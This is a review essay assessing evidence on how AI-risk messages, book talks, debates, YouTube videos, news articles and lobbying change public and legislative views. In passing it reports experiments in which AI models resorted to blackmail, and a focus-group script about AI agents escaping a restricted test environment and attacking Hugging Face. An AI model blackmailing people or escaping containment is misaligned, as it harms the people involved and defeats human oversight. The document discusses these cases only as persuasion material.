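Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who share the advocates' aims, make a different criticism in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced a public movement, and that advocates should talk about jobs and children instead. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI, and the others work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

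They give three psychological reasons, all taken from research on other subjects, and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these apply to AI. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death and may defend themselves by dismissing the message. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of very rapid progress sounds absurd to them. The third is that people engage best with things that relate to their own lives, which a takeover by AI does not.

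A possible counterexample to their account is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with affecting opinion and policy. They reply that the film did relate to viewers' lives, because millions of them remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be right, but they explained the film's effect after the fact. Their explanation would be more convincing if they had specified in advance which catastrophes people can imagine.

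The evidence that warnings have failed comes mainly from polls and internet searches. Concern about losing control of AI stayed at around 60 percent in polls, and few people searched for "AI extinction" even after famous open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Nobody knows how concerned people would have been without the warnings, and Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data illustrative.

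They then tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas ordinary ratings let them call everything important.

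Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The messages about children also varied least in how well they did, so their success did not depend on a single message. Mental health did badly largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist.

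The ranking shows that this sample found these particular extinction messages less compelling than the alternatives, but it doesn't show whether any of the messages works. Suppose 10 percent of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 14 percent after reading about extinction and 15 percent after reading about any of the other themes. Extinction would rank last even though it had added 4 percentage points. The ranking could also be the same if no message changed what people did. The study had no control group and did not count signatures or calls, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It also used only three messages per theme, so better-written messages about extinction might have ranked higher.

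Participants in the focus groups cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they rarely connected this to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about job losses can therefore be compelling without leading people to call a senator.

Even if it does, the senator may be asked for something else. Schattschneider's worry about widening a conflict applies here, since people who join a campaign over chatbots and children may be satisfied with an age limit. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for what they call spillover, in which outrage over a suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protections, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They accept that the campaign could stop at parental controls. They point out that environmental policy grew out of separate concerns, but they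 offer this as an analogy, not a prediction.

### A packet of alarming articles

If people defend themselves against warnings of catastrophe, giving them several in a row should have little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by writing that a model "thinks", changes people's views, and found little sign that it does. To check that their method could detect a change at all, they also gave some readers a packet of several catastrophe warnings, which they called Doomsday.

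The reading on AI risk contained seven or eight pages of excerpts from three texts: an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The analysis covers 97 people who read these excerpts and passed a comprehension test. Another 718 read neutral material on language models or on the systems that recommend films and products. All answered questions before and after reading. Higher numbers in the table mean a more positive view of AI's impact, more confidence in safety testing, or more agreement that humans could lose control.

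| Question | Doomsday readers, before and after | Change in the four neutral groups |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society | 2.25 to 1.85 (−0.40) | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | 2.17 to 1.85 (−0.32) | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans losing control of AI | 3.21 to 3.07 (−0.14) | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The evidence that the packet changed views of AI's impact is extremely strong. Hou and colleagues calculate that the data are about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had some effect than if it had none. For safety testing, the ratio is about 37.

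Readers of the Doomsday packet seem to have become slightly less worried about losing control of AI, probably because the researchers asked different questions before and after. Beforehand they asked, among other things, whether AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept. Afterwards they asked whether humans might be unable to switch advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group but least among Doomsday readers, which suggests that the packet did raise this fear compared with neutral reading. The researchers' own test, which compares Doomsday readers only with their earlier answers, was inconclusive. The questions on safety testing also changed, but there the neutral groups moved in the opposite direction to the Doomsday readers, so the packet's effect is easier to see.

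These readers did not dismiss what they had read, at least not immediately, which counts against the idea that people automatically reject talk of catastrophe. But they were hardly typical newspaper readers. They had no background in computer science, the researchers paid them $16.50 each, and they knew they would be tested. The researchers did not question them again a week later. Because everyone in the group read all three texts, the study also doesn't show whether the scientist, the overview or the blackmail experiment influenced them most.

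In an earlier pilot, reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts on AI risk to compare the arguments. Afterwards, 79 percent said the text had made them more concerned, and about 80 percent said they were more supportive of regulation. There was no control group, a fifth of the readers were friends and family, and people who have just read a warning can easily guess what answer the author hopes for. A story about gradually losing control scored highest, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. Wilson took a measure of those differences as a sign that the texts had changed readers' views, but it cannot show that. The pilot is useful mainly as a list of arguments to test properly.

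### Focus groups in the summer of 2026

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while listening to a script, so researchers can follow their reactions sentence by sentence.

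In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support the idea of catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a restricted test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard the story, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the real case had made future dangers believable. It recommended starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to Hugging Face, then catastrophe, and finally specific laws.

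This partly supports Trippenbach and colleagues, since the script begins with nearer harms. But the script still includes catastrophe, and it offers a way around the problem they raised, that people have nothing to relate an AI disaster to. This also suggests that warnings from company heads, which reporters like, may be weak evidence in the eyes of conservatives.

Focus groups can show how people react to a message, but not what effect it has. Everyone in a group hears the same script, so there is no comparison group that didn't hear it. One confident speaker can also influence the rest. The dial records whether somebody likes a sentence at that moment, which may have little to do with what they believe a week later. Engagious attributes a "sizable persuasive effect" to the Hugging Face story, but it also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For August, it included an acknowledgement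 that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced July's complaint that AI was making people dumber with one that AI was dehumanising them. The published summary gives no group sizes, dial scores or sponsor, so an outsider cannot judge how large or consistent the reactions were. An organisation could sensibly use focus groups to find a promising script, then test its effect by giving it to a random half of a large sample.

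### Concern, support and action

Trippenbach and colleagues think that extinction messages fail, while Hou and colleagues found that a packet full of them changed people's views in one sitting. Both could be right, because Trippenbach's team asked which message would make people act and Hou's team asked what people believed. Concern is the easiest of these outcomes to change. Headlines changed it in the Zurich experiments, and an evening talk and discussion seems to have changed it among a Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

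Support for a policy may depend less on concern about AI than advocates assume. In Engagious' July groups, participants supported six measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, including one that would make AI companies report worrying incidents. If voters in general are similar, advocates don't need to frighten them to win their agreement, and would do better to work on how much they care about the policy. The op-ed experiments suggest that articles can also persuade readers who don't already agree, but those articles argued for definite positions on taxes and railways. An article that only alarms its readers might not persuade them to support a bill.

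None of these studies reports measuring what people did afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi asked about signing a petition for responsible AI development and, in their second experiment, about AI policies, but their main text covers only the ratings of risks and benefits. Evidence from climate campaigning gives some reason for caution. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read letters written as if by someone living in 2050. The letters increased their empathy for people living then, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations.

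A better test of the dispute over messages would give each person an article on extinction, an article on jobs, or no article, then count how many contact their representative and record what they ask for. It would have to be large, because few people contact a politician after reading anything. Until someone runs this test, a charity cannot infer that worried readers will call their senator. Finding out whether senators would respond to the calls would require experiments on lawmakers.

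## What talks, debates, interviews and videos do to audiences

Studies of speakers and their audiences rarely have a comparison group because people choose whether to attend a talk or play a podcast, whereas researchers who test articles can decide who reads them. But the audience studies have the advantage of covering people who chose to attend or listen, while the op-ed experiments gave people texts they might never have opened.

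### A book talk at Harvard

A book can give its authors reasons to appear in public for months, whereas an opinion piece is usually old within a week. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025, and Nate Soares spoke about it at Harvard on 11 March 2026, at the invitation of the university's science division, its library and the Harvard Book Store. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues. He asked, for example, whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and may understand human goals better.

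Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Their main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies go largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

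About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most of them (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| How much people had heard of the arguments before | Number | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
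| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing at all. The main reason the newcomers moved most is probably that people who already know the arguments well learn little from a short talk. The newcomers did not simply have further to go, since all four groups started with similar estimates. The fall among experts comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for it weak. They also asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone whose view had just changed might remember having known less.

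Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. It comes from the 35 people who changed their answers:

(29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 / (1/2)^35 ≈ 3,734

The top of the fraction is the probability of this result if each person who moved had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, and the bottom is its probability if up and down were equally likely. The 29 in 35 comes from the data, which makes the ratio as large as it can be. Still, chance is a poor explanation for 29 people moving up and only 6 moving down.

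The lack of a control group is a bigger worry than coincidence, because nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room with Soares and then seeing his question again. Some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted, although the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the reported rise is too large. The two people on stage also wrote the study and chose the questions. They had an interest in the event having succeeded, though that does not make the figures wrong.

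People also became more confident in their estimates, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence (a correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. This is weak evidence, since someone influenced by the mood in the room would probably report both changes too.

Soares's audience was unusually concerned about AI risk before he spoke. In the first survey, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Agreement rose only to 96 percent afterward, because almost everyone already agreed, though the share who agreed strongly went from 73 to 85 percent. Kestin and Soares did not ask about any particular law. They also did not ask who had read the book, so the survey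 provides little evidence of how the book itself affects readers.

An event like this reaches few people. In the matched group, 23 more people moved up than down, and if the rest of the audience reacted the same way, the net gain was about 47. An op-ed with 200,000 readers would achieve the same gain if it moved about one reader in 4,300. A talk is therefore worth a speaker's time mainly if the people who attend have more influence than ordinary readers, or if many others watch the recording, which the hosts put online.

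### The Munk Debate

Soares had a moderator who raised objections, but no opponent trying to win. Munk Debates, a series held in Toronto, puts both sides on stage and has the audience vote on the motion before and after the debate. The side that gains votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. The motion on 22 June 2023 was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The hall was sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it.

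In the first vote, 67 percent supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Karl von Wendt (2023) writes in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to cast their second vote later by email. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many did. The organisers first put support at 61 percent and later updated it to 64. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the result as a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

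A swing of 3 points is too small to conclude much from. Even if the replies came from a random sample of the audience, the organisers would have needed nearly 1,000 of them to get the margin of error below 3 points, and people who answer such an email probably care more than those who don't. Von Wendt also used the video to check a show of hands among the people sitting behind the stage, and found it close to a tie. If the whole audience voted that way, Bengio and Tegmark lost by much more, but the video shows only one small block of seats.

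The scoring also works against whichever side starts with a majority. Suppose that neither side argued better than the other, and that one person in ten on each side changed their mind anyway. Support for the motion would become

67 − 6.7 + 3.3 = 63.6 percent

which rounds to the official result. LeCun and Mitchell may have been more persuasive than this, but the vote gives no reason to think so.

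Munk Debates (2023) also claimed, when publicising an article in The Hub, that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. The vote can't show that either. If 20 percent of the audience had turned against the motion and 17 percent in favour, the swing would still be 3 points, but 37 percent would have changed their minds. Kestin and Soares could count individual changes because they matched each person's two answers, and 39 percent of their audience moved in one direction or the other.

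Von Wendt sides firmly with Bengio and Tegmark, and had expected them to win easily. He offers explanations for why they did not, which he calls highly speculative. Mitchell dismissed the idea as science fiction, while LeCun accepted that AI smarter than people was possible but thought engineers would keep it under control. LeCun may therefore have looked like the moderate on stage, a radical flank effect that helped the side opposing the motion. Von Wendt suggests that pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, might have worked better. He also thinks that Mitchell's points, such as that people have always feared new technology, were familiar to everyone, while the arguments for the motion took more effort to follow.

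Familiarity can also make an argument less persuasive. One commenter on his article moved towards Bengio's position even though he thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, because he already knew and agreed with everything they said. That fits the pattern at Harvard, where views changed most among people who had heard the least beforehand.

Listeners can also get the facts wrong. Von Wendt first wrote that Bengio had put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 percent. Bengio wrote to him that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Von Wendt had watched the recording closely enough to make a table of everyone's positions, so less attentive listeners could easily have made the same mistake.

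The Harvard audience moved towards concern and the Toronto audience did not, but this doesn't show that warnings persuade people only when nobody argues back. The events were almost three years apart, during which AI improved a great deal, and the questions, the speakers and the way of counting all differed. The Munk vote suggests that two well-known sceptics, given equal time, left most of an already worried audience worried.

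### Putting a price on watch time

Videos reach far more people than either hall could hold, and YouTube gives their makers exact figures for views and watch time. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, used these figures to compare channels. Austin Chen works at Manifund, which has funded videos on AI safety, and he and Marcus Abramovitch wanted to know what the money had bought. Their measure is

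quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

which they then divide by the cost in dollars, including a fair wage for unpaid work.

Qa, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a random person from the world's population and higher for someone with more influence or talent. Qf, the fidelity of the message, is how well a minute of the video gets an important idea across compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known YouTuber on AI safety. Qm measures, from −1 to 1, how far the message agrees with what the person doing the calculation wants people to hear. A video that urges a pause in AI development might get 0.5 from someone who would have preferred it to recruit researchers, and a negative score from someone who wants AI to speed up.

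Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of videos on Miles's own channel, and that ten years of work had cost $1 million. This gives 31.6 minutes per dollar before any adjustment. He calculated that a dollar buys about 8 minutes of attention through YouTube promotion or a Super Bowl advertisement, and 10 minutes through paying people the world's average wage to watch. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and left the other two factors at 1, which gives about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

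Miles then gave his own figures in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. His channel had 46.4 million minutes of watch time. Abramovitch had also left out Miles's videos for Computerphile, a larger computer science channel, which added an estimated 97.3 million minutes. Miles had received only about $300,000 in grants.

| Figures used | Minutes watched | Cost | Minutes per dollar | After weighting by 12 |
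|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's first estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| Miles's watch time for his own channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| Adding Computerphile | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 | 1,724 |
| Counting only his grants as the cost | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

The highest result for the same person's work is 15 times the lowest. The last row is too generous because it treats Miles's unpaid time as free. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles had given up. The second and third rows differ only in which videos they count, yet one result is three times the other.

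The weight of 12 is even less well supported. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, mostly people he met at gathering places in San Francisco, to name AI safety YouTubers. All of them mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. This is decent evidence that Miles has recruited people to the field, but very weak evidence about his average viewer, because Abramovitch asked the sort of people Miles had already reached. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos on AI safety, objected that Miles also had the advantage of being first. If Miles were given the weight of 4 that Abramovitch gave the animated channel Rational Animations, his figure would fall from 379 to 126.

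The first version of the ranking understated the watch time of Trazzi's TikTok clips about tenfold, partly because he had sent Abramovitch the number of views instead of the minutes watched. The corrected figure was 4.15 million minutes for $26,000, or 160 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch weighted these minutes at 0.1, because people scroll through TikTok half-attentively and the clips came from other people's interviews. This reduced the figure to 16 adjusted minutes per dollar. Trazzi thought a weight of 1.0 was fairer, which would keep it at 160.

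Michael Dickens, another commenter, doubted that minutes were the right unit, since a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters much less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok came first and Miles came seventh. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute clip, and that he would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. Neither had data on what viewers did afterwards.

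For an organisation that wants a law passed, the result depends almost entirely on Qa. Abramovitch suggests that Qa could be as high as a billion if the only audience member is the President of the United States. At that weight, one minute of equally clear explanation to the President would be worth more than two and a half times the entire first estimate for Miles, which includes ten years of videos. Nobody has measured Qa, so the formula can make either private lobbying or public video look better by any margin, depending on the value chosen.

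### From watching to acting

Trazzi's more basic objection is that watch time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. The main example in his *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) is Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel that Abramovitch and Chen had left out. In May 2025, the channel released a video urging viewers to use a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI to email their representatives about AI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views.

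ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that got 1.4 million views, and Trazzi understands from people at both organisations that it produced many fewer emails than the Siliconversations video. He gives no number, but even 2,000 emails would be only one for every 700 views. He thinks the Siliconversations video did better because the whole video was about sending the email, while other videos explain AI risk and leave a link underneath. That is plausible, but the channels also have different viewers, and people who follow a small channel may be more willing to do what its presenter asks.

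Trazzi proposes replacing watch time with the number of views multiplied by the share of viewers who do what the video asks, while keeping the three quality factors. He admits that this would be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. A video would also score well for prompting emails to representatives even if the emails had no effect. Still, an email is an action by a viewer, and an organisation can count it without guessing at the quality of its audience.

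The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles and other items in traditional media, wrote in reply to Abramovitch and Chen that the group surveys people after showing them its work. On average, 22 percent came to see AI as an existential risk and still did when asked again later. From this he calculated that the group had changed the minds of about 1.8 million people. The 22 percent may be right for people who read or watched an item in a survey, but the 1.8 million depends mostly on circulation figures, which he accepts may be too high.

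### Interviews

None of these studies measured how a major broadcast or podcast interview changed its listeners' views on AI risk. Trazzi mentions that an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects AI to be uncontrollable, led many people to sign up for PauseAI, but gives no figure and no comparison with sign-ups in an ordinary week.

Without such figures, people judge an interview largely by who they think is listening. Chen wanted to include the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the ranking because heads of state and company leaders have said they like his show. Abramovitch refused because few of the episodes are about AI safety. Both think advertising rates are of some use in judging an audience's value. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, reported that podcasters can charge more per view than makers of ordinary YouTube videos, and that short clips earn 10 to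 100 times less. But advertisers pay to reach people who will buy things, so their rates may greatly understate the value of a committee aide on a modest salary to a charity promoting a bill.

Chen also pointed out that an interview can matter because of its effect on the guest. A prominent person who discusses AI risk on a programme puts his views on record and has to think about what he intends to do, even if few people watch. An advocate who later asks him to sign a letter or fund a campaign can start from what he said.

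Audiences may miss most of an interview. Abramovitch assumed that people watch a third of a video on average, but Trazzi reported that viewers of his most popular podcasts watched about 12 percent. For a one-hour interview, that is about seven minutes instead of twenty. Audio listeners may stay longer, the host of another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, told Abramovitch. But on YouTube, a guest who waits until the end of the hour to call for a reporting law will reach only a small part of the audience.

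## Field experiments on the press and on lawmakers

Besides persuading readers, an advocate needs people to talk about the issue and officials to act on it. Field experiments can measure these two effects, which surveys of readers do not. Researchers randomise part of the ordinary work of a newspaper or a legislature, such as the week a story appears or the bills a lawmaker hears about, and record what people then do. Most of the experiments below concern subjects other than AI, so an AI policy organisation has to judge how far the results apply to AI.

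### Articles and public discussion

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small news outlets, including The Nation and Ms. Magazine. For each of 35 experiments, they chose a policy area and two consecutive weeks in which they expected no big news about it. A group of two to five outlets agreed on a subject in that area and wrote roughly one article each. The researchers tossed a coin to decide whether the outlets would publish in the first week or the second, then compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks. According to MediaShift (2017), the outlets kept full control over what they published and could withdraw at any time. The 11 policy areas included immigration, climate and abortion, but not technology.

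The experiments led to about three extra articles each, and King and colleagues estimated that these produced 13,166 more posts over the week. They also express this as 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume, which is easy to misread as a 62.7 percent rise. They counted posts for six days, so the average rise was nearer 10 percent:

13,166 / 0.627 ≈ 21,000 posts on a normal day

13,166 / (6 × 21,000) ≈ 10 percent

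That is still about 4,500 posts for each extra article, which seems a lot for small outlets. King and colleagues measured about 26,700 extra page views, or two for every extra post. The number may be this low because their data covered only some of the outlets and people can react to a post without opening the article behind it, but the true effect on posts may also be smaller than estimated. The researchers suggest a rough range from near zero to about twice the estimate. They kept adding experiments until results were statistically significant three times in a row, and studies that stop at such a point tend to overestimate effects. But they chose quiet weeks, and articles may have more effect when an issue is already in the news.

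Only about 570 of the extra posts were about the articles' specific subject. A charity that places three articles on incident reporting might therefore start a conversation about AI in general, in which few people mention reporting. Supporters and opponents of the articles' position both posted more, and the balance moved about 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' side. Attention also faded quickly, with page views of the articles down 95.7 percent by the sixth day.

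In *48 News Outlets Experimented For Five Years To See What Drives Twitter*, a critic told BuzzFeed News that the study showed only that people retweet stories once somebody publishes them. King replied that politicians are unlikely to pass a bill about something nobody discusses. He may be right about major laws, but the takeover rules Culpepper describes were important, and legislatures settled them while hardly anyone was paying attention.

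People can also discuss a story without changing their minds about policy. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with Focus Online, a large German news site. In four experiments with about 15,200 readers in all, they replaced the site's home page with a copy they controlled. Some readers saw a true story, for example that crime had fallen, and others saw a false version in which it had risen. Afterwards, 68.5 percent of readers of the true story said crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 percent of readers of the false one. The same stories in the sponsored section, where anyone can buy space, produced a difference of 23.7 percentage points.

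The effects on attitudes and policy preferences were close to zero in all four experiments, whereas readers in the op-ed experiments moved about half a point on a 7-point scale. The difference may be due to the texts. An op-ed argues for a policy at length, while the German readers saw two or three sentences of fact that were only loosely connected to the policy questions. For example, someone can support or oppose facial recognition in public places whether crime is rising or falling. If the same is true of AI, readers will learn from a newspaper report that a serious failure happened, but the charity will still have to argue that a reporting law is the right response.

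### Emails to state legislators about AI

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested messages about AI on lawmakers. In late 2021, they and a leading AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 U.S. state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar for legislators that December.

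The versions combined three kinds of content with two themes. One kind told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Another gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The third, a control, only described the think tank and linked to its website. One theme was technological competition, including the rivalry between the United States and China, and the other was the social and ethical effects of AI.

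An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expertise, even on a technical subject.

These are relative increases, so the number of extra offices depends on how many responded to the control email. The next table shows three possibilities. The rates in the first column are assumptions, as is the equal split, with about 2,430 offices receiving each kind of content.

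| Assumed control rate | Control offices engaged | With expert information | With a story | Extra offices from stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 31 | 33 | 8 |
| 5% | 122 | 156 | 163 | 41 |
| 10% | 243 | 311 | 326 | 83 |

Even at the highest of these rates, about 87 percent of the offices that received a story would have ignored it. Stories and expert information would differ by 15 offices at most. But an email costs almost nothing to send, and a few dozen additional offices could be worthwhile for a small organisation that has nobody in most state capitals.

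Part of the increase may have little to do with AI, because a busy aide has more reason to click on a link to a fact sheet or a story about a wrongful arrest than on a link to a think tank's website. Most advocates would have guessed that offering something specific helps, as the comparison shows. The more surprising result is that the type of material hardly mattered.

Schiff and Schiff also report, in an article for a London School of Economics blog, that legislators engaged equally with ethical and economic messages, regardless of party. They had expected the economic messages to do better because policymakers often discuss AI as a source of innovation. However, the ethical messages concerned harms such as wrongful arrest, so the results do not show how an office would respond to a warning about human extinction. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT appeared. Schiff has since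 surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states to examine whether AI policy, which at first seemed bipartisan, is becoming a party issue.

Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, which is encouraging for a charity that wants to reach newcomers. But so did offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Legislators in states that meet for only about a month a year, who have the least help in understanding AI, are therefore the least likely to engage with an email.

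A click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. The person who clicked may have been an aide who never mentioned the email to the legislator, or may have read the story and disagreed with it. Opening a fact sheet also takes only a minute, while supporting a bill can lose a legislator donors or allies. Schiff and Schiff were studying agenda-setting, meaning which problems officials attend to, and clicks and attendance are reasonable measures of that.

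Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg tested which types of information elected politicians and candidates choose to read. The options included news stories and reports of what rival parties were discussing, but statistics about a problem and information on public opinion attracted the most interest, according to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*. An organisation that has published an article and commissioned a poll might therefore do better to put the poll at the top of its email.

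### Who gets a meeting

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) studied the next step, getting a meeting. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group with about 3.5 million members, asked to meet with the offices of 191 House members to seek support for a bill to ban a chemical. All 191 were from one party and had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns agreed to attend. The group told a random selection of offices that these people were donors and described them to the rest only as constituents.

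Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. An article quoted on Election Law Blog reports that only 2.4 percent of the offices not told this offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review written for campaigners, advises that being a constituent helps in getting a meeting. It may well help, but everyone CREDO proposed was a constituent, and most of them were not offered a meeting with anyone senior.

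The researchers randomised what the offices knew, not whether anybody gave money. Some offices may have taken the mention of donations as a sign that CREDO cared unusually strongly about the bill. In a later summary, Kalla and Broockman note that the donors were ordinary people whose names the staff would not have recognised, and suggest that large donors could get access much more easily. The experiment also measured only access, so it does not show whether officials who met donors became more likely to support the ban.

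### What private briefings do to lawmakers' positions

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) asked whether information changes a lawmaker's position. He worked for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators in a Southern state. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and drew four at random for each legislator. He briefed 76 legislators one to one over a month and recorded which bills they cosponsored, a public way of showing support.

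Legislators cosponsored nearly 10 percent of the bills on average, and a briefing raised this by about 5 percentage points, a relative increase of roughly 60 percent. With 76 legislators and four bills each, that is about 15 extra cosponsorships from a month of meetings. The briefings could also reduce support. Legislators whom Zelizer told about a drafting error in one bill were less likely to cosponsor or vote for the bill.

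Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), reports that briefings also influenced legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed. The effect on them was nearly 80 percent as large as that of a direct briefing, though only for bills that reached the floor. A charity with time for only a few meetings may therefore also influence the officemates of the legislators it meets.

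The briefings had the largest effects on legislators whose ideology already inclined them towards a bill, which fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying helps allies. Briefings did not convince legislators unlikely to support the bill, so better information made legislators more divided. The bills also concerned veterans, whom few politicians want to oppose, and the person giving the briefings worked inside the legislature.

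*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports four experiments, run in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, that tested whether lobbyists could do the same. In the first, a citizen advocate and a legislative staffer gave the same information about veterans' bills to different legislators, chosen at random. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support. The table shows how often legislators publicly supported the measures.

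| Who supplied the information | How | Measure of support | Control group | Informed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate, 2016 | Meeting | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Legislative staffer, 2016 | Meeting | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Email | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Trade association president, 2018 | Email | Tweet | 0.0% | 0.0% |

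Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators listen to policy information but are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature, rather than a hired professional. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him but won no additional support that the researchers could detect.

I would be less sure than they are that the messenger made the difference.

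The staffer's lead of about 10 percentage points falls to 4 once the researchers adjust for the bills each person drew. The advocate's result comes from only 96 pairs of legislator and bill, 13 of which led to a cosponsorship. If the pairs are independent, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so his true effect could be anywhere from −10 to +4, and he may have done as well as the staffer.

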